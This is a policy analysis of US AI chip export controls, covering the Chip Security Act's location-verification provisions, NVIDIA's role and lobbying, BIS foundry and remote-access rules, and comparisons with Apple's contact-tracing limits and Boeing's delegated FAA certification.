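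The bill is close to passing but is not yet law. In July 2026, lawmakers moved to put it and two other measures on chip exports into the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. China's government denounced the plan, as Chow (2026) reported in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*. On 3 December, Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, signalled his support for the first time, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal describes Scott's approval as the last one needed, since House and Senate leaders had already agreed to include the measures. As of 4 December, the negotiators had not released the final text.

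### How the bill changed

Huizenga, one of the original House sponsors, drafted a new version as an amendment to the House defence bill. His *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), dated 28 June, is more cautious than the bill he sponsored thirteen months earlier.

| | Bill of May 2025 | Amendment of June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| First requirement | Within 180 days | Within one year |
| Preparation | A feasibility study before any more invasive measures | An assessment before the first requirement as well, with a report within 210 days and draft rules within 270 |
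| What counts as a check | Location verification, by a method the bill does not specify | On-site audits, signed statements by trusted companies, signals to landmark servers, or other methods the Commerce Department accepts |
| Kill switches | No requirement | No requirement |

Some of the amendment's provisions that favour the industry appeared in earlier versions. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, describes the 2025 draft as avoiding mandatory kill switches and postponing measures such as chip slowdowns until after a study. The longer deadline also appeared before June. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes a one-year limit from the March 2026 committee version.

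The change in wording between March and June may matter more than the extra six months. The committee version required checks "to the maximum extent practicable", while the amendment requires them "to the extent consistent with the recommendations" in the Commerce Department's report. If the department recommended only periodic inventories of chips in foreign data centres, the amendment would not require any chip to respond to a landmark server.

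Companies would have a good deal of influence over those recommendations. The department would have to consult firms in the supply chain and find checks that were technically feasible and cost-effective and that preserved American technological leadership. It would also consult university researchers and independent security experts, who could challenge the firms' claims but often wouldn't have access to the designs.

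The amendment would also have the department develop incentives for companies to adopt the checks and suggest how export controls might allow chips with them into more countries. This is close to the trade that CNAS proposed. The department could waive the requirements only if it found that they unduly burdened American competitiveness and were inconsistent with national security, and only after it had tried its other powers against foreign chips that escaped the rules. It would have to give Congress thirty days' notice of a waiver, with a detailed numerical analysis.

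Stronger measures could take much longer. The department would have two years from enactment to assess improvements, including protection against tampering, and up to two more years to require them. If the bill became law in December 2026, the first such requirement might not come until December 2030, and the department could decide not to require any. Rehman, who writes as a layperson, also objects to the word "periodic" in the clause on audits, because an owner who knows when inspectors are coming can move the chips beforehand.

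The amendment is far from compute authorization. It does not direct the department to require a kill switch, a change to a chip's hardware, or geofencing, which would stop a chip from working outside a permitted area. It does not cover chips inside the United States, or foundries such as TSMC unless they design the chips they make. The department could, however, record the location and user of each exported chip and require designers and sellers to supply that information. An authorizing body would need a similar record.

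### Did the industry get the changes it wanted?

The amendment begins with a feasibility review, which the trade associations had requested in their July 2025 letter. This was at most a partial success for them, because they wanted the review to come before any legislation, and the amendment makes it part of a law that goes on to impose a requirement.

Resemblance is also the only public evidence of a connection. Rehman assumes that pressure from the Semiconductor Industry Association lengthened the deadlines but offers no evidence. The associations certainly opposed the shorter timetable, and the committee might have given way to their objections, but its members might just as easily have noticed on their own that 180 days was short. Transformer mentions critics who pointed out that major changes to a chip's architecture take two or three years, although the proposed check would need only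 firmware.

Huizenga, who offered the amendment, had also sponsored the stricter bill. He may have weakened it because he needed votes from colleagues who were closer to the industry, because the Commerce Department wanted more time, or because he had changed his mind about what would work. Drafts with comments, or letters between his office and the companies, could show why he did it. Carpenter and Moss require evidence that an industry's own action caused a shift in policy, so by their standard the change to the bill does not yet count as capture.

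### Trust, security and smuggling

NVIDIA's best argument is that foreign customers cannot verify the limits of the tracking. A landmark server gets only a rough distance to the chip, but a customer in Riyadh or Jakarta cannot read NVIDIA's firmware to confirm this. After the bill passed, the customer would also know that the US government could order changes to how its chips were checked. A company could promise to measure only delay and later send an update that did more. Buyers had already learned to worry about this from the Clipper chip, an American encryption chip of the 1990s with built-in access for officials.

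If enough customers lost confidence, they could turn to Huawei or other Chinese suppliers. The US government would then have fewer chips to track and less influence over the companies that used them. Chinese chips are still well behind in quality and volume, so a sudden mass switch is unlikely. But governments that build data centres for their own use may accept slower chips in return for independence.

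Tracking could also make chips less secure. Code that answers messages from outside the building gives attackers another target, and the same flaw could be present in every chip that ran it. Operators who keep sensitive machines off the internet would have to either connect them or accept inspections. The amendment would have the department consider whether stronger checks created new vulnerabilities and give priority to reducing them.

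The industry's complaint that the method is untested is weaker, though it has some merit for large deployments. A demonstration on a few H100s shows that the chip can sign a reply quickly enough, but it gives little indication of how often compliant chips would fail the test in thousands of buildings with different networks and firewalls. If a million exported chips were checked monthly and one in a thousand failed for innocent reasons, the already short-staffed bureau would have 1,000 false alarms a month to sort out. The bill's supporters reply that the associations have set an impossible condition. According to the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the associations want the method "validated at a global deployment scale" before the law takes effect, but nobody is likely to deploy it globally without a law.

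Supporters can also point to the scale of smuggling. A Financial Times investigation cited by Transformer found that $1 billion worth of NVIDIA chips had reached China in three months. Erich Grunewald of IAPS told Transformer that shipments range from a handful of GPUs to 10,000 at a time. Huang said in 2025 that there was no evidence of AI chip diversion, but by the Senate hearing on 3 December 2026 he acknowledged that smugglers were taking computers with NVIDIA chips into China. In *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*, a commentary for the conservative Heritage Foundation, Dorsey (2026) argues that the United States has no idea where its most important chips go and that routine location checks are a practical way to find out.

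Much of the technology was also available before the debate began. Petrie told Transformer that, according to NVIDIA's documentation, the key needed for location checks is already in the processors. IAPS thought a systematic rollout might take as little as six months. NVIDIA announced monitoring software seven months after Cotton introduced the bill, which makes the original deadline look demanding but not absurd. The comparison is imperfect, because a tool that helps a willing customer count its chips can be much simpler than one meant to catch a customer who is lying.

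### Leverage, lobbying or a real limit?

Engineering limits probably explain little of the delay in introducing a basic location check. Independent experts thought in 2025 that it was feasible, researchers demonstrated it on NVIDIA's chips, and NVIDIA later sold software with a location feature. Technical doubts are more convincing about a version that could resist a determined owner's attempts to defeat it, and the amendment postpones most of the work on that version.

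Ordinary lobbying could account for NVIDIA's influence over the Chip Security Act. The trade associations opposed the bill in writing in 2025 and 2026. Faisal reports that in 2025 NVIDIA also lobbied, with White House backing, to keep another chip export bill, the GAIN AI Act, out of that year's defence package. Senator Jim Banks, who sponsored the GAIN AI Act, told Huang at the December hearing that NVIDIA had spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists to fight it. That bill would have restricted sales, which requires no new function in a chip, so NVIDIA's influence over it did not come from being the only firm able to carry it out.

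There is less evidence that NVIDIA used its position as an indispensable implementer. Nobody has reported that it refused to build location checks or offered to build them in return for a weaker law. Congress had not yet required the checks, so the company had no mandate to refuse. If Foster's account is right, NVIDIA did not even tell him that building them was impossible.

His account does suggest that NVIDIA had a less obvious advantage: it could reassure a technically expert lawmaker in private and let its trade association argue the opposite in public, without putting its own name to either claim. A spoken assurance to one congressman was of little use to colleagues who had the association's written doubts in front of them. There is no proof that NVIDIA planned this, but a committee could have made such ambiguity harder to maintain by asking the company for a signed answer in May 2025.

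The delay in Congress also had other causes. Most bills never become law, and sponsors often wait for the annual defence bill because it almost always passes. The historian Chris Miller told Transformer that White House policy had shifted towards protecting American chip companies' market share. The government was relaxing its own limits on sales to China, so it had less reason to hurry a bill against smuggling.

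Without a law, NVIDIA made the decisions itself. It offered tracking as an optional product in December 2025, then made it compulsory a year later for some customers, whom it selected. Grunewald says that smugglers usually work through a shell company or distributor in a third country, which imports the chips legally, relabels them and sends them on to China. A distributor that never runs a data centre would not obviously fall under a rule for neoclouds. The 100,000 GPUs that Fleet Intelligence covered in November would fill only one large training cluster.

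NVIDIA's change of policy nevertheless fits poorly with the theory that irreplaceable firms can hold out. Competitors still could not write firmware for its GPUs, yet NVIDIA moved from an optional tool to a compulsory one three days before its chief executive appeared in the Senate. Political pressure seems a likely reason, especially since NVIDIA depends on the same government for export licences. NVIDIA said it made the change to fight smuggling, and the software may simply have been ready after a year in use. The company may also have hoped that a programme it adopted voluntarily would persuade Congress to ask for less.

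If the act passes in a form close to the June amendment, the Commerce Department will have about seven months to recommend a mechanism. Fleet Intelligence will be the easiest choice, because NVIDIA has already built it and customers already run it. If the department instead wanted its own landmark servers and a check that customers could not switch off, it would need new firmware from NVIDIA. NVIDIA would then have to decide, for the first time in this dispute, whether to build something that the government required and that NVIDIA had not chosen itself.

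## How have US chip rules shared out exemptions and delegated checks?

The US government already relies on chip makers, foundries and cloud companies to carry out its export controls, and the Chip Security Act would give companies a new duty. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security published two such rules in January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, and a third on 19 November 2026. Each exempts some companies from licence requirements and makes others check chips or customers. An exemption may reflect technical dependence on a company, but it may also result from lobbying or serve a government aim such as good relations with an ally.

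### Country tiers and trusted companies

The AI Diffusion Rule would have extended licensing of advanced AI chips to most of the world. The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes limits that depended on the buyer's country:

| Country | Limit on advanced chips |
|---|---|
| 18 close allies and partners | None |
| Most other countries | About 50,000 GPUs per country, or 100,000 if its government signed an agreement with the United States |
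| Countries under a US arms embargo, including China | The bureau would normally refuse a licence |

Outside the embargoed countries, orders of up to about 1,700 GPUs needed no licence and did not count towards a country's limit. The White House expected most orders to fall into this group, especially those from universities and hospitals.

A company could avoid the country limits by obtaining trusted status. The national version was open to companies from any country not under embargo and let them buy up to 320,000 GPUs over two years. The universal version was for companies from the United States and close allies. It let them build data centres around the world with a single authorization, within limits that the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework* (2025) sets out. An American cloud company with a million controlled chips would have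 had to keep:

- at least 500,000 of them in the United States;
- at least 750,000 in the United States and allied countries together;
- no more than 70,000 in any other single country.

It could therefore have placed 250,000 chips outside the allied countries if it spread them over at least four other countries. It could have placed up to 70,000 in one of these, more than the 50,000 available there to all companies without trusted status combined.

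Universal status was much less useful to a small company, because it limited the chips a company could put in each country to 7 percent of its total. A company with 10,000 chips could have put only 700 in each country, fewer than the 1,700 that anyone could order without a licence. The limit exceeded 1,700 only for companies with more than about 24,000 chips. Smaller companies could have applied for national status instead, but they would have needed approval for particular locations.

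Foreign policy easily explains the country tiers. Trusted status may partly reflect the government's dependence on cloud operators. The government wanted large foreign data centres to be run by operators that met its security standards, and it had no staff to run or guard them itself. Hyperscalers already had secure buildings and customer records. But they do not seem to have dictated the terms, because they had to keep half their chips in the United States, a limit they are unlikely to have wanted. That limit served the White House's stated aim of keeping the training of leading models in the country.

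Lobbying may also have played a part. The White House consulted industry, Congress and foreign governments for ten months before it announced the rule. The consultation gave companies a chance to ask for favourable terms, but it does not show that any particular company obtained them.

### The rule that nobody enforced

NVIDIA condemned the AI Diffusion Rule on the day the White House announced it, and other companies and foreign governments objected too. Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply, but on 13 May the new administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) gives two main reasons: the rule would have burdened companies and stifled innovation, and it would have damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-tier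 status.

AP's *Trump administration rescinds curbs on AI chip exports to foreign markets* (2025) describes the repeal as a response to complaints from the technology industry and other countries. Industry lobbying is therefore a plausible cause, but not the only one. The new president had already revoked his predecessor's main order on AI, and the foreign governments had their own reasons to complain.

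The government's dependence on implementers explains little of this. The rule mostly limited sales, so NVIDIA could have complied by shipping fewer chips. The government did not need NVIDIA to design a circuit or sign any firmware, and a refusal to cooperate would simply have been a violation. Companies that disliked the rule would have needed to persuade politicians even if NVIDIA had ten equal competitors.

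The way the government dropped the rule created an exemption it may not have intended. According to NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms*, the May 2025 announcement made it possible to sell advanced chips to Chinese companies' operations outside China. About a year later, the department issued guidance saying it would enforce the licence requirement for those companies wherever they were. The guidance did not require data centres to stop using chips they had already received, and it is unclear how many chips were sold in the meantime.

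The bureau formally removed the Diffusion Rule in November 2026, eighteen months after it had stopped planning to enforce it. Morrison Foerster note that the bureau kept one of the rule's exceptions, for chips moving through development, production or storage. A chip may cross several borders between the foundry, the packaging plant and the finished server, and requiring a licence for every journey could delay the whole industry. This exemption has the clearest technical reason of any in the rule, because it follows from how companies make chips. The government would have had good cause to grant it even if no company had asked.

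### The TSMC dies in Huawei's processors

The second rule concerns foundries, which may not know what the chips they make can do. In October 2024, the research firm TechInsights took apart one of Huawei's Ascend 910B AI processors and found a die (the piece of silicon that carries a chip's circuits) made by TSMC. TSMC had stopped supplying Huawei in 2020 because of US export controls.

Reuters reported that the die matched one TSMC had made for Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer. Sophgo denied doing any business with Huawei. TSMC stopped supplying Sophgo, and in January 2025 the bureau added it to the Entity List, which names organisations that need a licence to receive American technology.

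In April 2025, Reuters reported that a US investigation of TSMC could end in a penalty of $1 billion or more, since the law allows a fine of up to twice the value of the transactions. A fine of this size would be good evidence that the US government is willing to punish a foundry it cannot replace. Leniency would be harder to interpret, because a customer may have deceived TSMC about where the dies were going.

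### How foundries became the checkers

The Bureau of Industry and Security published the Foundry Due Diligence rule three months after the discovery. The rule, *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), describes persistent evasion through intermediaries and shell companies. A designer could misstate what its chip would do, and the foundry often had no good way to check. The foundry's contract might forbid it to analyse the design file, and the chip's performance could be hard to judge even with the file.

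Under the earlier guidance, foundries were supposed to be suspicious of products with more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips use. But some chips with fewer transistors could also exceed the performance limits, and a customer could order smaller dies and have another company combine them in one package.

The new rule begins from a presumption. If a foundry makes a logic chip with a process of the 16/14-nanometre generation or a more advanced one, the bureau presumes that the chip is a restricted data-centre chip. The foundry then needs a licence wherever it would need one for an AI chip, unless one of these conditions applies:

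1. The designer is "approved" or "authorized".
2. The foundry packages the chip itself, outside China, Macau and other embargoed countries, and attests that the finished product has fewer than 30 billion transistors.
3. A packaging company on the bureau's approved list gives the same attestation.

For products without high-bandwidth memory, the limit rises to 35 billion transistors in 2027 and 40 billion in 2029.

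The foundry estimates the transistor count by multiplying the area of the die by the number of transistors the process can fit into a square millimetre. If a process fits 100 million, a die of 280 square millimetres counts as 28 billion, which is below the limit. Two of these dies in one package count as 56 billion, which is well above it. The check therefore depends on the packaging company as much as on the foundry.

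The Bureau of Industry and Security explains that it preferred measurements that manufacturers could verify. A foundry already knows which process it used, and it can learn the transistor count from the packaging company. Using these convenient measurements made the control stricter, because a foundry could no longer rely on its customer's description of the chip. So even if firms shape rules through what they can measure, as this example might suggest, those rules are not necessarily lenient.

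### Approved and authorized designers

The bureau's first list of approved designers had 33 companies, including NVIDIA, AMD, Apple, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft. An approved designer's own statement about a chip's performance can settle whether the chip needs a licence. The government thus lets companies such as NVIDIA classify their own chips, but it reviewed their records before approving them and can suspend them or remove them from the list.

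The bureau's dependence on NVIDIA probably helped put the company on the list. NVIDIA knows its own designs better than anyone else, and if the bureau had not trusted the largest AI chip designer, it would have had to examine nearly everything the company made. But the list also includes Boeing, Honeywell and Nokia, which are not indispensable to AI computing. They had long records of buying advanced chips and complying with export controls, and the bureau wanted to concentrate on customers it knew less about.

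Authorized designers went through less vetting. They qualified if they had their headquarters in Taiwan or certain friendly countries, had no parent company in an embargoed country, and agreed to give the foundry information about themselves and their chips. The foundry passes this information to the bureau every three months, with a form covering, for example, whether a customer seems to be overpaying or has named a freight company as the final destination. According to the bureau, the eligible countries provide the vast majority of foundries' revenue, so most designers could carry on without a licence.

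The bureau gave foundries the reporting job because they are hard to avoid. Very few foundries can make these chips, while many companies design and package them, so a handful of foundries could report on all the others at a low total cost. The same concentration makes an inaccurate report more harmful, since there may be no second foundry whose records would expose it.

TSMC, like Samsung and Intel, is also on the list of 24 approved packaging companies. It can make a die, package it and attest that the product is below the limit, while earning money from the order. Removing TSMC from the list would change little, because the second condition lets any foundry attest to chips it packages itself. The bureau would instead have to amend the rule or threaten a fine.

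But the rule also constrained the companies, so it was not simply an exemption they wrote for themselves. Foundries and others had asked for clearer instructions, and the bureau responded by presuming that their advanced chips were restricted. The rule took effect in January 2025 and gave them only until the end of that month to comply.

Designers had a more generous timetable. Their authorized status was originally going to become temporary after 13 April 2026. A designer would then have to apply for approval and would keep the status for only 180 days after applying. Less than a week before that date, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) moved it to 31 December. A designer that applies on the last day could remain authorized until late June 2027, almost two and a half years after the rule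 took effect.

The stated purpose of the extension was to give companies more time to apply and the bureau more time to process their applications. The bureau expected the extension to bring 75 more requests and 20 more approved designers. A company might have asked for the extension, but the bureau's workload is enough to explain it. Faster work by TSMC would not have gotten the designers vetted, and the extension mainly benefited TSMC's customers.

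In November 2026, the government gave chip designers in places that need a licence for AI chips fewer ways to overcome the presumption and persuade a foundry that their product is unrestricted. According to Morrison Foerster, the changes depend on the location of the designer and of its ultimate parent company's headquarters. They do not change the treatment of NVIDIA or other approved designers.

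### Renting chips instead of buying them

For years, a Chinese company that could not import an advanced chip could legally rent one in another country. Since 2009, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had held that providing computing power through the cloud was not an export, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The chip stayed in a country such as Malaysia or Singapore, and only the customer's instructions and results crossed the border.

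The rule of 19 November 2026 narrows that gap. An exporter now needs a licence if it has "knowledge" that advanced chips will go to a data centre that provides a significant volume of computing power to companies from China, Macau or other embargoed countries. This includes companies whose ultimate parent is from one of those countries, such as a Singapore subsidiary of a Chinese company. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) provides for case-by-case review of licence applications.

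A significant volume means more than 12,000,000 TPP. TPP, or total processing performance, is a chip's speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the length, in bits, of the numbers it works on. An H100 performs about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers:

- One H100 has 990 × 16 = 15,840 TPP.
- The threshold equals 12,000,000 ÷ 15,840, or about 758 H100s.

At 8 bits, the chip is twice as fast and the numbers are half as long, so the result is the same. Fewer chips of a newer, faster model would reach the threshold.

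This is a low limit by the standards of leading AI models. A cluster of 758 H100s running at 34 percent of its rated speed for 90 days would perform about 2 × 10^24 operations, a fiftieth of the 10^26 that earlier US rules treated as a very large training run. The limit is also less than half the 1,700 GPUs that the Diffusion Rule would have let a buyer order without a licence.

Morrison Foerster add that data centres count as one if their operator has networked them to share work. A Chinese company that rented 700 H100s from each of several unconnected operators might still stay below the threshold. It would struggle to train one large model that way, but it could run several smaller jobs.

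### What must a data centre know?

The knowledge standard leaves much of the checking to companies. Under US export regulations, knowing something includes being aware that it is highly probable, and officials can infer knowledge when a company deliberately ignores the facts, so an exporter cannot protect itself just by asking no questions. It might still ask only easy questions, accept a plausible answer and leave the government to prove that it should have looked further.

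The bureau expects data centres, chip exporters and foreign foundries to investigate their customers thoroughly, including their direct and indirect owners. All of these companies earn money from the customers they are supposed to investigate, so they have little commercial reason to look for problems with a very large one. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, relays reports of $12 billion in chip deals between NVIDIA and Megaspeed, the Singapore company that McQue reported was suspected of selling remote access to Chinese firms. Some of those chips may also have gone to China.

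Cloud companies can see how much computing each customer rents, so the government would have found it hard to write a remote-access rule without them. The duty to check customers reflects this dependence, but it is a burden, and the companies would presumably have preferred to remain free to rent to Chinese customers without a licence.

Another rule from 2026 delegates such checks even to buyers in China. In January, the government published conditions in the Federal Register (2026) for licences to sell certain chips there. The buyer has to screen remote users to keep out unauthorized ones, and shipments of a product to China and Macau cannot exceed half of what the seller ships to customers in the United States. If NVIDIA shipped a million chips of one model to American customers, it could send up to 500,000 to China and Macau. The government can easily check the shipment limit from sales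 records, but checking the buyers' screening from Washington is much harder.

### The exemptions in the November rule

The November rule also requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, which the government considers likely places for smugglers to divert them. Companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States are exempt if the exporter files the required reports. Microsoft could therefore receive chips at a Malaysian data centre without this licence, but a Malaysian company would need one for the same chips.

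The government has more power over Microsoft, whose records and assets are largely within reach of American courts, and it openly wants the world to use American technology. These two facts are enough to explain the exemption, though the chips themselves give no reason for it. American cloud companies may well have lobbied for it too, since it gives them an advantage over local rivals, but benefiting from it does not prove that they asked for it.

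The exemption covers only the licence for the five countries, so an American company's data centre in Malaysia still needs a licence to provide more than 12,000,000 TPP to Chinese companies. If the hyperscalers had used their position to shape the rule, one might expect them to have protected that business too.

A separate exemption covers commercial recommender systems, which choose the products or videos that online shops and social media companies show their users. The Bureau of Industry and Security says these systems do not pose the same threat to national security. The distinction is reasonable, and the exemption also spares some large Chinese customers and the data centres that serve them. The exemption could have come from the government's own judgement or from an industry request.

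This exemption could be hard to enforce. Companies train recommender systems on the same kinds of chips as other AI models, so an operator could not tell whether a customer needs a licence just from seeing that it is training a model. The operator would have to rely on the customer's description or examine the work more closely. If the operator made an honest mistake in its report, the government might never find out.

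Data centres that already served Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. Those that continue without one will "face future export restrictions". The government cannot switch off chips that are already abroad, so it threatens to withhold future shipments. That threat is serious for an operator that plans to expand with American chips, but weaker for one that has all the chips it needs or can buy Chinese ones.

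The grace period has a practical justification, since a large operator cannot immediately trace the ownership of every customer and the bureau needs time to review applications. Ninety days is also too short to look like a concession won by delay.

### Who wrote the November rule?

The Bureau of Industry and Security issued the rule, but according to its press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury Department and the National Security Council, which advises the president.

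Chip companies deal with the bureau constantly. If they had built up sympathy or personal connections there, moving the drafting elsewhere would have reduced the influence these gave them, but it would not have made the companies easier to replace. Even if the Treasury wrote a stricter rule, it would still need exporters and data centres to identify the customers.

Politics had also made it easier for the government to act against the industry's wishes. The rule appeared days after Jensen Huang stepped down as NVIDIA's chief executive, following reports about his ties to a business associate at Megaspeed. The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* reported that the rule could help the department answer its critics. If Culpepper is right about quiet politics, so much public attention would have weakened the industry's influence.

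The November rule is therefore evidence against a strong version of the argument about implementers. NVIDIA and the cloud companies were as hard to replace in November as in May 2025, yet the government restricted a profitable business and made them check more customers. However, they did not have to build new hardware. An operator could comply by investigating its customers and turning some away, so it could hardly claim that the rule was technically impossible. NVIDIA could more easily make that claim about a licence check inside the chip.

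Companies also had no formal chance to comment before the rule took effect. US law lets the department issue export controls this way, and it did the same with both rules in January 2025. Companies can comment until 19 January 2027, and Morrison Foerster advise them to pay particular attention to the 12,000,000 TPP threshold and how the government adds up linked data centres. They may keep confidential business information out of the published versions, but most of their requests should be public. If the government later raises the threshold or loosens the definition of linked data centres, researchers can compare the changes with what each company requested and why.

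## What happened when other public bodies relied on firms to run their controls?

US chip rules have seldom asked companies to build something new, but public bodies in other fields have needed more from firms than checks and reports. Contact-tracing apps in 2020 needed access to a part of the iPhone that Apple controls, and the US aviation regulator relies on Boeing employees to help approve Boeing aircraft. Governments that want to cut a bank off from international payments need help from SWIFT, a Belgian financial messaging company. In the 1990s, the US government designed the Clipper chip but needed manufacturers to use it. These four cases ended differently, so comparing them may help show when a public body's dependence on a firm gives the firm leverage.

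### Contact tracing on iPhones

In the spring of 2020, health authorities wanted an app to warn people who had spent time near someone with Covid-19. The app would send out random codes over Bluetooth, a short-range radio in nearly every smartphone, and record the codes it received from phones nearby. The strength of the signal would give a rough idea of the distance. There were two main designs:

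- **Centralised:** when a user tests positive, the phone uploads a record of its contacts to a server, and the health service decides whom to warn.
- **Decentralised:** the server publishes only the codes of infected users. Each phone downloads them and looks for matches, so the health service never learns who met whom.

Britain and France both chose a centralised design for their contact-tracing apps, but an iPhone normally stopped such apps from using Bluetooth unless the phone was unlocked and the app was open. According to MacRumors' *France Wants Apple to Lift iPhone Bluetooth Restrictions* (2020), Apple designed this limit to protect privacy, and it applied to apps that would move the collected data off the phone. No government could remove the limit, because only Apple can change the iPhone's operating system, just as only NVIDIA can sign firmware for its GPUs.

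France asked Apple for an exception in April, hoping to launch its app by 11 May. French officials said Apple refused, NDTV reported. Apple and Google were preparing their own decentralised system, which they released on 20 May. France's digital minister, Cédric O, had already rejected it. He told a French broadcaster, in remarks quoted by Cult of Mac, that it raised problems with privacy and with connecting to the health system. A French government press pack announced a parliamentary vote on the national app for 27 May and gave 2 June as the next deadline. France kept its design and accepted that the app would work less well on iPhones.

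Britain started a trial of its contact-tracing app on the Isle of Wight on 4 May 2020 and expected to launch it nationally in the middle of the month. The wider test-and-trace service opened on 28 May without the app, according to Digital Health's *Results of first week of test and trace are in* (2020). The problem was that the app could detect only 4 percent of iPhones, according to News OnTheWight's *Coronavirus Contact Tracing App*.

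On 18 June, Britain gave up its own design for a contact-tracing app. In the UK government's *Next phase of NHS coronavirus (COVID-19) app announced*, officials said they could not get contact detection to work on certain operating systems by themselves. They also said the rival system did not yet estimate distance in the way they needed, and they offered to share their own work on distance with the two companies. Trials of a redesigned app began in August. Boseley (2020), in *England's Covid contact-tracing app will reach 70% of those at risk*, reported that it would work with 99 percent of phones and correctly identify about seven in ten people who had spent more than 15 minutes within two metres of an infected user, though it would still have trouble with the two-metre boundary.

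Apple and Google therefore decided how an app could use the phone, and Apple refused the exception France wanted. They had less control over when Britain got a working app. Their system came out 16 days after the British trial began, and the head of the unit that developed Britain's app had argued that waiting for it would cause delay. Britain might have had a working app sooner if it had planned from the start to use their system.

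Apple had no obvious financial reason to refuse, and people who worry about government databases may think it made the right choice. But a company, not a health ministry or a parliament, decided how far officials could go in collecting this information from iPhones.

Neither government used a law to force Apple to change the iPhone, which is a large difference from most plans for compute authorization. France's response would also be harder to copy with chips, because a licensing system that left out NVIDIA's would miss much of the world's AI computing, while an app that misses most iPhones can still warn some people.

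### Boeing employees who act for the regulator

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approves the design of each new aircraft model. Every finished plane then needs an airworthiness certificate, which confirms that it is safe to operate. The FAA lets manufacturers' employees do much of this work on its behalf under Organization Designation Authorization (ODA), a programme that dates from 2005. The FAA (2026) describes Boeing's ODA unit as an independent group that sits within the company and represents the agency.

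The FAA needed people who understood the aircraft, and Boeing had far more of them. The agency had 47 oversight staff, while 1,500 Boeing employees acted on its behalf (Gates, 2021, *Watchdog highlights 'weaknesses' in FAA oversight, urges further reform*). By 2016 the agency had delegated 87 percent of the certification work on the new 737 MAX, according to Fierce Electronics' *Federal audit of Boeing 737 Max certification questions lack of FAA oversight*. The delegated work included the plans that covered MCAS, new flight-control software.

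Boeing added MCAS because the MAX's larger engines changed how the plane handled. The software could push the nose down without any action by the pilots, and a single faulty sensor could trigger it. This happened on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both planes crashed, killing all 346 people on board.

Two official inquiries explained the FAA's failure differently. The US Department of Transportation's internal watchdog, the Office of Inspector General, concluded in 2021 that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established process, but that the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash. It also found that the ODA unit's structure did not make its members independent enough. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), by Democratic staff of the House Committee on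 Transportation and Infrastructure, was harsher and blamed "regulatory capture" for grossly insufficient oversight. It also found that some Boeing employees who acted for the FAA had raised important problems inside the company but had not kept the agency adequately informed.

The FAA had reason to distrust the arrangement before the crashes. By 2015 it had 13 enforcement investigations open against Boeing. In these it found, among other things, that employees who were supposed to represent the agency had represented the company. Boeing settled by paying $12 million and faced up to $24 million more if it broke the agreement. The $12 million was about 0.015 percent of the more than $80 billion in gross profits Boeing made between 2010 and 2015, when most of the violations occurred.

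In a survey from early 2020, 54 percent of employees in the FAA's certification service said that it did not delegate work appropriately, and 56 percent said that too much outside influence was affecting safety. These employees had evidently not adopted the industry's view, although their managers might have. But the employees still lacked the time and information to check what Boeing was doing.

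The FAA misunderstood the MCAS software it approved, and Boeing, which was best placed to correct the misunderstanding, failed to do so. This failure did not require any bargaining, and nobody has shown that Boeing threatened to stop certifying planes unless the FAA accepted the software. A body that licensed AI chips could make a similar mistake if it relied on the chip maker's account of how well a licence check resisted tampering.

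### What Congress changed, and what Boeing got back

The Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act became law on 27 December 2020, according to the Senate Commerce Committee. The act gave the FAA more control over the company employees who act on its behalf. It also barred the agency, after two years, from certifying a new airliner without a modern system that helps pilots rank cockpit warnings.

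The MAX is a version of a 1960s design and did not have such a system. The FAA had repeatedly excused earlier 737s from current cockpit standards because the plane had a good safety record (AviationPros, *Congress Clears FAA to Certify Boeing 737 MAX 7, MAX 10 Unchanged*). Two new versions, the MAX 7 and MAX 10, were going to miss the deadline. In July 2022, Boeing's chief executive said the company might scrap the MAX 10 if the plane had to meet the new standard, according to TRENDS MENA. Boeing lobbied for months, and that December congressional leaders put a waiver into a government spending bill (Shepardson, 2022, *U.S. lawmakers back key Boeing 737 MAX deadline waiver*). In return, Congress required safety improvements on all existing MAX aircraft.

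Boeing obtained an exemption after warning that it might withdraw a product. But any large manufacturer can warn that a rule will end a product and cost jobs, whether or not its employees carry out checks for the government. The episode is therefore better evidence of lobbying and of governments' general dependence on business than of leverage gained by carrying out those checks.

The FAA had more success in taking work back. It stopped letting Boeing issue airworthiness certificates for the MAX in 2019 and for the 787 in 2022, and FAA inspectors took over the job. When the agency cleared the MAX to fly again in November 2020, it also decided for itself whether the design changes met its rules, according to HSToday. Boeing was still involved in the process, and investigators for the Senate Commerce Committee found that the company had inappropriately influenced the FAA's simulator tests of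 how quickly pilots would react to an MCAS failure.

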